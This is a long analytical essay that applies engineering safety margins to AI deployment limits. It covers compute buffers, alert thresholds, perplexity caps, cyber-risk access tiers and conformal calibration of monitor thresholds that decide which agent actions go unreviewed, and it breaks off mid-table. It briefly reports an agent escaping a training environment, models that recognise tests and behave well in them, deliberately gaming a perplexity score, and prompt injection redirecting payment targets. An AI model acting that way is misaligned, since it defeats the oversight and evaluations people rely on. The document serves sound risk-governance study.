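Suppose a model has just barely passed its tests, and the company starts a 120-day training run that will use 12 times as much effective compute. If compute accumulates steadily, the new model reaches four times the old level on day 40, when the tests begin, and the dangerous level on day 60, which gives the testers 20 days. With twice as many chips they would have 10, so a fixed compute buffer gives testers less time when training is faster.

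The buffer also leaves little room for other errors. If poor elicitation hid capability gains equivalent to doubling compute, the new model would become dangerous on day 30, ten days before the next compute-triggered test.

Anthropic therefore derived the factor of six from its testing schedule. A structural code writer would have started from a tolerable chance of missing a dangerous model, then estimated how much abilities can increase within a fourfold increase in compute and how far tests tend to underestimate them. Checking the factor afterwards would require a model that crossed the danger threshold and a record of how much compute was added between the warning and that point.

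Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it was aiming for tests at every sixfold increase. None of these documents contains a calculation that explains the difference.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with a more flexible procedure. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It also asked its staff to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. A forecast can reflect information that a fixed factor can't, such as an unusually promising training method, but outsiders have little to check when the forecast is informal.

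### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework applies the safety margin to test results. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn staff that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought revised versions might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. That November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level.

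So the alarm came early in this case, which is rare evidence of how an AI safety margin performed. The evidence is weak, because we can't tell from one early alarm whether the threshold was well placed or far too cautious, and because Google itself judged whether the models had reached the critical level.

A calibrated alert threshold would depend on how much scores jump from one model to the next. Suppose the critical level on some test is 80 points, and the gains from each model to the next are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 6. If the alert threshold is 70, the successor to a model just below it has a 50% chance of reaching 80. To reduce that chance to 1%, the threshold has to be 10 + 2.33 × 6 = 24 points below the critical level, at 56. Developers could do this calculation now with their own past models' scores, although with only a few generations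 the standard deviation would be very uncertain.

### Treating doubtful models as dangerous

Companies have also used an unquantified margin, taking precautions before confirming that a model poses the risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer rule out that biological and chemical weapons risks made them necessary, though it had not established that they did. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

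This approach can cover errors that nobody knows how to quantify, and in both cases it led to more protection than a simple reading of the evidence required. But it works only as long as tests can show that some models are safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify their releases partly by upper bounds on risk, and argues that the benchmarks that could supply them are running out. Once none are left, a company has to treat every new model as dangerous or accept weaker evidence. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, which would at least be hard to saturate.

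OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company doesn't need a numerical limit to give up a release, but outsiders can't tell whether the model missed the bar narrowly or by a lot.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, graded the published policies of twelve companies. The graders took 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

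The graders also combined the best existing practice on each criterion into a hypothetical policy, which would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but they would still reach only about half of the standard the graders took from other industries.

Almost none of the companies had defined a numerical risk tolerance or a capability level at which they would pause development. Without a risk tolerance, a company cannot derive a safety margin, however good its tests are.

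The scores rate written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. It could also raise its score just by adding the right paragraphs. The assessment is therefore better evidence of what companies have committed to than of how safe their models are.

### Anthropic's reasons for preferring judgement

Anthropic moved further away from fixed margins when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" that their models are safe. A developer could base an early argument mainly on what its models can't do, but would later need evidence about how they behave and how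 closely staff monitor them.

This helps when the technology changes every few months, because a company that wrote down a list of tests in 2023 might now be running tests that every model passes. Anthropic acknowledges the main drawback, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early version of this, and METR agreed with a conclusion while finding the argument for it inadequate.

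The policy still contains some numbers. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if progress is double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year.

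The requirement for a full doubling protects mainly against false alarms. Progress could become 1.8 times as fast, enough for effective compute to grow 52-fold in a year, without meeting this part of the threshold. A conservative limit would be set below the level that causes concern, as Google's alert thresholds are. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

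The new policy also drops the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers do. Anthropic argues that society cares about the combined risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Whether that is right depends on how much a pause changes what the others do. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 9.6%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 8.6%. If its absence raises the risk from each of the others to 1.2%, the total rises to 10.3%. Even a fairly small increase, to about 1.11% each, would cancel the benefit of the pause. But Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect, and it wrote in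 its policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

OpenAI did pause alone two months later, in September, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

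### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared limit based on a single measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The loss is the average inside the brackets, including the minus sign. Researchers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text.

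In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

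Perplexity avoids some problems of other tests because it can't run out of hard questions and developers can measure it before they build a finished product. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), it has also continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Its main weakness is that much of a model's ability comes from later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards to do tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would give developers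 a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The perplexity comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and the published figures may not correct for this.

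Ivanov checks this more widely in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for other models, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

A developer could use Ivanov's figure of 52% of the usual speed of progress to estimate how long a margin would last. Suppose the best models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and a perplexity limit takes effect when they are 10 points below a dangerous level. They would then gain 7.8 points a year and reach the dangerous level in about 15 months, with a 95% interval of 11 to 23 months. The true time could be even shorter, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov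 gives this as one reason to doubt that the result will carry over.

Gaming is a different problem because it makes the measurement itself misleading. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 learns to give one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its perplexity rises to about 5, so it looks weaker although its useful abilities have hardly changed. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who could inspect the training data and methods would catch the obvious tricks. They are less sure about honest changes that also alter the score, such as a new way of dividing text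 into tokens.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that models could catch up very quickly if a limit is later relaxed or a company breaks it, because researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them while the limit is in force. The delay would still be worth having unless the harm from this faster progress outweighed the value of the extra time. For that reason, they support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party oversees it, though they would prefer one that also restricted research on training methods. They consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

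Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first perplexity limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. To set the limit, someone would have to measure how often monitoring fails at different levels of perplexity, and check whether two models with the same perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning are equally easy to monitor.

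## How could a deployment limit be calculated from uncertain risk estimates?

AI developers don't currently derive their margins from a target probability, but they could by following the steps structural engineers use. Those steps begin with a load, a resistance and the scatter in each.

### Load and resistance for an AI system

The load is the hazard a model creates under a given form of access. It can be measured as expected harm per year, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. The resistance is the largest hazard society can tolerate with safeguards in place. Suppose society tolerates $1 billion of expected harm a year, and filters and user checks prevent 90% of the harm a model would otherwise do. The resistance is then $10 billion a year, so a hazard of $4 billion is acceptable but one of $20 billion is not.

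Errors in expected harm tend to multiply, so it helps to use a log₁₀ scale, on which a step of 1 is a factor of ten and products become sums. The limit state is

g = log₁₀(tolerable harm) + log₁₀(safeguard factor) − log₁₀(hazard) = 0

where the safeguard factor is the number by which safeguards divide the harm, 10 in this example.

An operating limit mostly reduces the load on a system. For example, the owner of an old bridge that turns out to be weak limits the weight of trucks crossing it, while the designer of a new bridge can add steel. A developer with a finished model is more like the owner, because restricting who uses the model is easier than changing what it can do.

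The mapping is inexact in several places. The stress at which steel yields is a physical property, whereas people have to decide how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That economic threshold is more than a hundred times California's figure of $1 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI partial credit for the definition but objects that the company's capability thresholds are not explicitly linked to it.

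The threshold for failure is also less sharp than it is for a beam. A model whose expected harm is 10% above the tolerable level is only slightly worse than one 10% below it. A 1% chance of exceeding that level is therefore much less alarming than a 1% chance that a building collapses.

Finally, engineers know what they are testing. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, traditional safety arguments assume that designers specify a system before they build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not even control when that model changes. (A later section deals with changes after calibration.)

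### A worked margin

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured these errors properly, although the earlier evidence on test scores suggests they are large.

Testers estimate the expected harm from a model under some form of access, with its safeguards in place. On a log₁₀ scale, the errors in this estimate have standard deviations of 0.2 for sampling, 0.3 for elicitation, 0.5 for translating scores into harm, and 0.4 for the performance of the safeguards. An error of 0.5 on this scale is a factor of 3.2. On average, the tests also make the model look half as dangerous as it is, which is a bias of 0.3. The standard deviation for elicitation accounts for uncertainty about the size of this bias.

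If the four errors are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is

σ = √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.735

Suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance that the true harm exceeds the tolerable level. In a normal distribution, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the margin is

0.3 + 2.33 × 0.735 = 2.0

or a factor of about 100. If society tolerates $1 billion a year, the developer can allow only those forms of access for which the estimate is below about $10 million.

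With the European building target of β = 3.8, the factor would be about 1,240 and the limit about $800,000. That seems too strict for a threshold that a model can slightly exceed without much consequence. The limit would also depend on the far tail of a curve that the developer has only assumed.

Nuclear engineering has a precedent for the 1% figure. Engineers rate a component's earthquake resistance by the level of shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 5%. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, a common shortcut is to use the level at which the chance of failure is 1% when natural randomness and lack of knowledge are combined. If randomness and lack of knowledge have the same standard deviation, the two rules agree, since 1.645 + 1.645 and 2.33 × √2 are both about 3.29.

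A developer who cared only about average harm could use a much smaller margin. On a log scale, an underestimate by a factor of ten adds far more harm than an equally large overestimate removes, so the average true harm is higher than the median, by a factor of

exp((0.735 × ln 10)² / 2) = 4.2

Doubling this to allow for the bias gives a margin of about 8. With that margin, the harm would exceed the tolerable level in about one case in five. That might be acceptable for a long series of small decisions, but it is hard to defend for an irreversible release.

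### Splitting the margin into partial factors

As with the beam, the developer can split the margin so that each error carries its own share. The partial factor for an error with standard deviation σᵢ is

γᵢ = 10^(2.33 × σᵢ² / σ)

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Partial factor |
|---|---|---|
| Translating scores into harm | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Performance of safeguards | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Elicitation | 0.3 | 1.9 |
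| Sampling | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Under-elicitation bias | none (a fixed 0.3) | 2.0 |

Multiplied together, these give back the factor of about 100.

The table shows where better evidence would help. If the testers ran enough trials to eliminate sampling error, the margin would fall only from 100 to about 88. If they halved the error in translating scores into harm, it would fall to about 48. If auditors instead measured how often people get past the safeguards, they might halve the error in that estimate, which would reduce the margin from 100 to about 64.

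Correcting the bias through better elicitation would also halve the margin, but it would double the estimated harm on average. These changes would cancel out, so the developer would gain no extra freedom.

A regulator could publish default factors like these and let developers with good evidence use smaller ones, as the new European concrete code does for builders with less scatter. This would give developers a reason to measure what matters most.

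The largest factor will be hard to reduce. In the nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues built, no single quantity accounted for most of the uncertainty in total harm, so a precise estimate of one quantity, such as the number of attackers, would leave most of the uncertainty. They also say that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these quantities. Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would supply some, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state's espionage service.

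The standard deviations are guesses too, and the margin is very sensitive to them. If all four were 50% larger, the factor would rise from 100 to about 730. By comparison, doubling the scatter in the load on the 210 kN beam raised the required ratio only from 2.10 to 2.87. A poor estimate of the scatter has a limited effect in structural engineering, where errors are 10% or 20%, but it can change the decision when typical errors are factors of two or three.

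The experts' risk estimates may well be too low. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that the experts' ranges cover only uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

### When the errors go together

The factor of 100 also assumes that the errors are independent. In general,

σ² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

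where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between errors i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. If every correlation is 1, the standard deviations simply add up to 1.4, and the margin becomes a factor of about 3,600. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is about 800.

The errors are unlikely to be perfectly correlated, because chance variation in ten trials is unrelated to how many criminals would use a model, but some of them probably share causes. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could make its abilities look less dangerous and its safeguards look more effective than they are. If only the elicitation and safeguard errors are correlated, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin rises to about 155.

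Some of the quantities used to translate scores into harm are also correlated. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success. They would expect more people to attack when success is more likely, but for simplicity they don't measure that connection. An attacker's skill can also affect every step of an attack, and they recommend modelling such a shared cause explicitly.

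Having different teams estimate different parts of the calculation should help, especially if they use different methods. It would help less with assumptions that the whole field shares. For example, if nobody has thought of a certain kind of attack, all the teams will leave it out.

### Choosing who gets access

A capability threshold specifies what a developer must do as its models improve, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it leaves largely open who may obtain the capability. A developer can use a calibrated limit to decide this. It estimates the expected harm from each form of access, multiplies each estimate by the margin, and chooses the most open form for which the result stays within the tolerable level.

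In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a model of cyber risk that makes it possible to calculate a deployment limit from uncertain risk estimates. The model divides attacks into ten kinds and calculates the annual harm from each kind by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, much as Murray and colleagues did.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, publicly available online, would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed at a cost of $4 million each. That comes to $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion.

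They then multiply the harm by an exposure factor for each form of access, with public online access set to 1. Open weights have a factor of 2 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. When only vetted users have access, the factor is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

| Form of access | Exposure factor | Estimated extra harm per year | Below $1 billion? | Below $10 million? |
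|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion | No | No |
| Public online access | 1 | $68 billion | No | No |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion | No | No |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $320 million | Yes | No |
| Developer's own staff | about 0 | under $10 million | Yes | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues compare these estimates with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law. Without a margin, the developer could give vetted users access, but with the margin of 100, only its own staff could use the model. If the errors are as large as in the worked example, there is about a 40% chance that the true harm with vetted users exceeds $1 billion, even though the estimate is less than a third of that amount.

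The same figures give a target for safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, the developer has to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. With the margin of 100, the target is about 0.015%. Anterola and colleagues recommend that auditors check whether the 1.5% is met, since calling a scheme "trusted access" doesn't show that it keeps out the people it should.

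Nearly all the inputs, including every exposure factor, are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. Their two estimates of how often a capable model would complete a large corporate attack are 60%, from a simulated attack, and 8.4%, from multiplying the chances of the separate steps. This sevenfold gap suggests that a standard deviation of 0.5 for translating scores into harm is not too large.

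The $1 billion benchmark is a weak point too. California's law applies it to a single incident, but the risk model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Low-skilled phishing, malware and fraud, and ransomware against small firms, account for 73% of the $67.9 billion. If the researchers' $500 billion baseline is right, an extra $1 billion would raise global cybercrime by only 0.2%. A society might well accept that increase in return for a useful AI model, so public access may fail this comparison mainly because the benchmark is so strict.

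The model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. When the researchers assumed instead that better defence would cancel 75% of the low-skilled attacks, the total fell to about $31 billion, still far above the benchmark. The conclusion about public access therefore doesn't depend on this assumption alone.

### Who has to prove what?

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, or "floor", for all developers. It uses The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its exact binomial interval was above zero.

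This approach would have treated two models from April 2026 the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards because the model had reached the company's "High" cyber threshold. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

A single success is enough to trigger the safeguards, even though the researchers state the rule in terms of an interval to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. The safeguards are required when the interval excludes zero, and any success rules out a rate of exactly zero, because a model that can never complete the attack will never record one. After 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is about 0.25%, so the safeguards are required.

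The rule treats successes cautiously but is lenient towards failures. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row and passing. After ten failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound; the earlier figure of 31% was the top of a two-sided interval. The researchers list completion rates below 5% for models that failed all of their 10 or 15 attempts, but supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes 59 straight failures.

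The rule also has little connection to their estimates of harm. They estimate that a model that never completed the attack would still add about $50 billion of harm a year with public access, fifty times the benchmark. They say the floor marks a real change in what models can do, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. That is a fair reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't make the floor a calibrated limit.

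If the highest acceptable success rate is 5%, the choice between a lower and an upper bound determines whether opponents of deployment must show that the rate is above 5% or supporters must show that it is below.

| Successes | Attempts | Lower bound (95%) | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.7% | 51% |
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.05% | 4.7% |

If the regulator restricts a model only when the lower bound is above 5%, someone has to prove that the model is dangerous. None of the four models in the table is restricted under this rule, including the one that succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and a developer benefits from running few tests. If the regulator instead permits a model only when the upper bound is 5% or lower, the developer has to prove that the model is safe. The models with ten attempts are then restricted, and the developer benefits from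 running more tests.

The margin in the worked example uses an upper bound because it must allow for how high the true harm could plausibly be. Murray and colleagues give an example that uses a lower bound instead. If a model scores above a certain level, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". That would be a strong reason to withdraw the model, but failing to reach 90% confidence in such damage would not show that the model was safe.

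For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues sketch a floor based on a high estimate of the risk. It would apply if, at the 90th percentile of simulated estimates, AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by a set amount, such as two. So a 10% chance of that much help would be enough, provided the help came at the stages hardest for attackers. They can't yet apply this rule, because nobody has collected the estimates it needs.

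*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe. It recommends that they do so through safety cases, which are structured arguments supported by evidence, and adds that governments would need enough expertise to check them. Putting the burden on developers seems right for decisions to widen access, since they control most of the evidence. A lower bound on risk makes more sense for penalties, because a regulator should have to show that a limit was broken.

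Establishing an upper bound on risk can be expensive. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 59 attempts use 5.9 billion tokens. Some harmless models will stay restricted because nobody has paid for enough tests.

### Beliefs about a few systems

The 1% in the worked example reflects the developer's belief and isn't based on a count of past AI disasters, so a critic might object that it isn't a real probability.

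Structural engineers have the same problem. They have used failure probabilities for more than 50 years but still disagree about what they mean, according to *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025). JCSS's *Annex D* treats these probabilities as degrees of belief. It says that reading them as the frequency with which real structures will fail is "out of the question", because the data are almost always too scarce. It also rejects treating them as formalities with no meaning outside the procedure, because engineers could not then update them with new data or use them to weigh costs against risks.

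Even for a natural load such as wind, some of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Li explains in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records and understand it better as the records grow.

Some beliefs are still better supported than others. JCSS's probabilities come from a large group of experts and must not contradict whatever data exist. Murray and colleagues ran a small check of their cyber estimates by secretly replacing 3 of 12 probabilities with false ones before a cybersecurity expert reviewed them. The expert challenged all three. One reviewer is not much evidence, but someone guessing would probably have missed at least one.

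The small number of AI systems is a more serious difficulty. JCSS claims only that its probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions, as long as the experts' intuition isn't systematically too optimistic or pessimistic. It relies on calibration to common practice to limit such bias. Writers of building codes can calibrate across thousands of buildings, but AI developers release perhaps ten leading models a year and have no established practice known to be safe.

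Suppose developers set 20 limits, each with a 1% chance of being too loose. If the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one limit is too loose, and if any are, probably only one or two are. If all 20 rely on the same mistaken translation from scores to harm, there may be a 1% chance that every one of them is too loose. The average number of bad limits is the same in both cases, but a shared mistake can leave no good limits to make up for the bad ones.

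To show from past limits, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% are too loose, developers would need 299 in a row without a failure, which would take about 30 years at ten limits a year. They would also have to recognise a failure when it happened. For example, Anterola and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.5 with public access amounts to an 11% rise in global cybercrime, but the baseline is so uncertain that developers could hardly confirm or refute the estimate from annual figures.

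Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about AI without determining them. JCSS makes a stronger case for doing the calculation anyway. Engineers have to use judgement either way, and a probability makes that judgement explicit, so JCSS considers going back to rules without probabilities "no realistic alternative". A developer who releases a model on a hunch also makes assumptions about all the errors in the worked example, but outsiders can't see them.

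Developers can check some of those assumptions within months. They can forecast a range for how much a score will rise with a larger token budget, or for how often outside auditors will get past the safeguards, and increase the corresponding partial factors if results fall outside the forecast ranges too often. These checks would not test the translation from scores to harm, which has the largest partial factor.

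## What can test data guarantee without a probability model?

The margin in the worked example depends on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which nobody has checked. A developer can drop that assumption and rely only on counts from tests, but establishing that a probability is small then takes an enormous number of tests.

### Counting clean trials

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

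n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Target | Failure probability | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| β = 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 41,000 |
| β = 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a β of 3.8 would take 66,000 trials. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 41,000 trials without a failure.

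Structural engineers use a modest number of measurements to establish how much strengths and loads vary, then calculate the failure probability from that, instead of testing 41,000 copies of a beam to see whether one collapses. However, as the beam examples showed, the answer depends heavily on the assumed tails of the strength and load distributions.

### Conformal risk control

An operating limit often takes the form of a threshold on some score. A developer who tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the most convenient one will tend to underestimate the risk, because the choice exploits chance features of the data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that a simple correction deals with this, whatever probability curve the data follow. The procedure is as follows:

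1. Collect n past cases and label each with what actually happened.
2. Give each case a score that is available before the outcome is known, such as a monitor's estimate of how suspicious an action looks.
3. Define a loss for each case that is never more than some maximum B, and never rises as the threshold gets stricter.
4. For each possible threshold, work out the average loss R over the n cases.
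5. Choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the average loss the developer will accept. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

This guarantee needs the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. (The next section deals with what happens when conditions change.)

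If the developer knew the losses of all n + 1 cases, including the new one, they could pick the least strict threshold that keeps the average loss at or below α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. Because the developer can't see the new case's loss, they use the largest possible loss, B, in its place. This gives the same threshold or a stricter one, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α.

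The term B/(n + 1) also limits how small α can be. Even if none of the past cases caused a loss, the left-hand side is B/(n + 1), so no threshold can meet an α below that. With 99 cases and a maximum loss of 1, the smallest possible α is 1%. A developer who wants 0.1% needs at least 999 cases. With fewer cases, the procedure falls back on the strictest setting available, such as sending everything to a human.

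Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average, then checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average missed was 9.87%, so the method used almost all of the permitted error. But the results had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer who calibrates once may still end up above the limit.

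The guarantee can fail badly if a stricter threshold sometimes increases the loss. This might happen if extra reviews overloaded human reviewers and led them to approve dangerous actions. One remedy is to use, for each threshold, the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach. It splits the original proof in two and shows that the guarantee holds if the procedure is stable, and that the procedure is stable if the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter.

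### Which actions may an agent take alone?

Suppose a company has an AI agent that manages customer accounts. A monitor scores each proposed action from 0 to 100 for suspiciousness. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The company has 999 past actions, of which reviewers found 40 harmful. It counts a loss of 1 when a harmful action goes ahead without review and 0 otherwise, and it will accept an α of 1%.

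When each loss is 0 or 1, the rule only requires counting the harmful actions that would have gone ahead. If there are k of them, the company needs (k + 1)/1,000 to be at most 1%, so k can be at most 9.

| Threshold | Actions that go ahead | Harmful ones among them | (k + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 940 | 22 | 2.3% |
| 60 | 860 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 790 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 700 | 4 | 0.5% |

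The operating limit is a threshold of 50. The agent can take 79% of its actions alone, and the expected rate of unreviewed harmful actions is at most 1%.

If the company wants to be 95% confident that this particular threshold keeps the rate below 1%, it can use the exact binomial bound from the previous section instead. The upper bound for 9 harmful actions in 999 is about 1.6%, which is too high. For 4 harmful actions it is 0.9%, so the company would choose a threshold of 40. People would then have to review 30% of the actions.

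Several groups proposed limits of this kind for AI agents in 2026. *CORA* (2026) controls the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate a mobile phone, with a budget the user sets. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores an agent's whole run, which may end in acceptance, another search for information or human review. In medicine, *CRC-Router* (2026) decides whether to accept each finding from an AI system or pass it to a person, and counts a loss when it accepts a wrong one.

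### When the average hides a dangerous group

Some of an agent's actions matter more than others. When an agent pays an invoice, text hidden in an email might change the wording of the payment message, which hardly matters, or the account that receives the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by dividing the fields of an agent's commands into roles, such as content, credentials and targets (the recipients of messages or payments). A field is violated when untrusted text changes it against the user's intent.

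If a role makes up a share p of all fields, a limit of α on the overall violation rate allows a rate of up to α/p within that role. Targets were about 12% of the fields in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. In one set of tests with an overall limit of 10%, the system let through every attack on a target field, even though the overall violation rate was only 2.9%.

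Their solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role. They compared the two approaches by replaying recorded runs of six language models under attack.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
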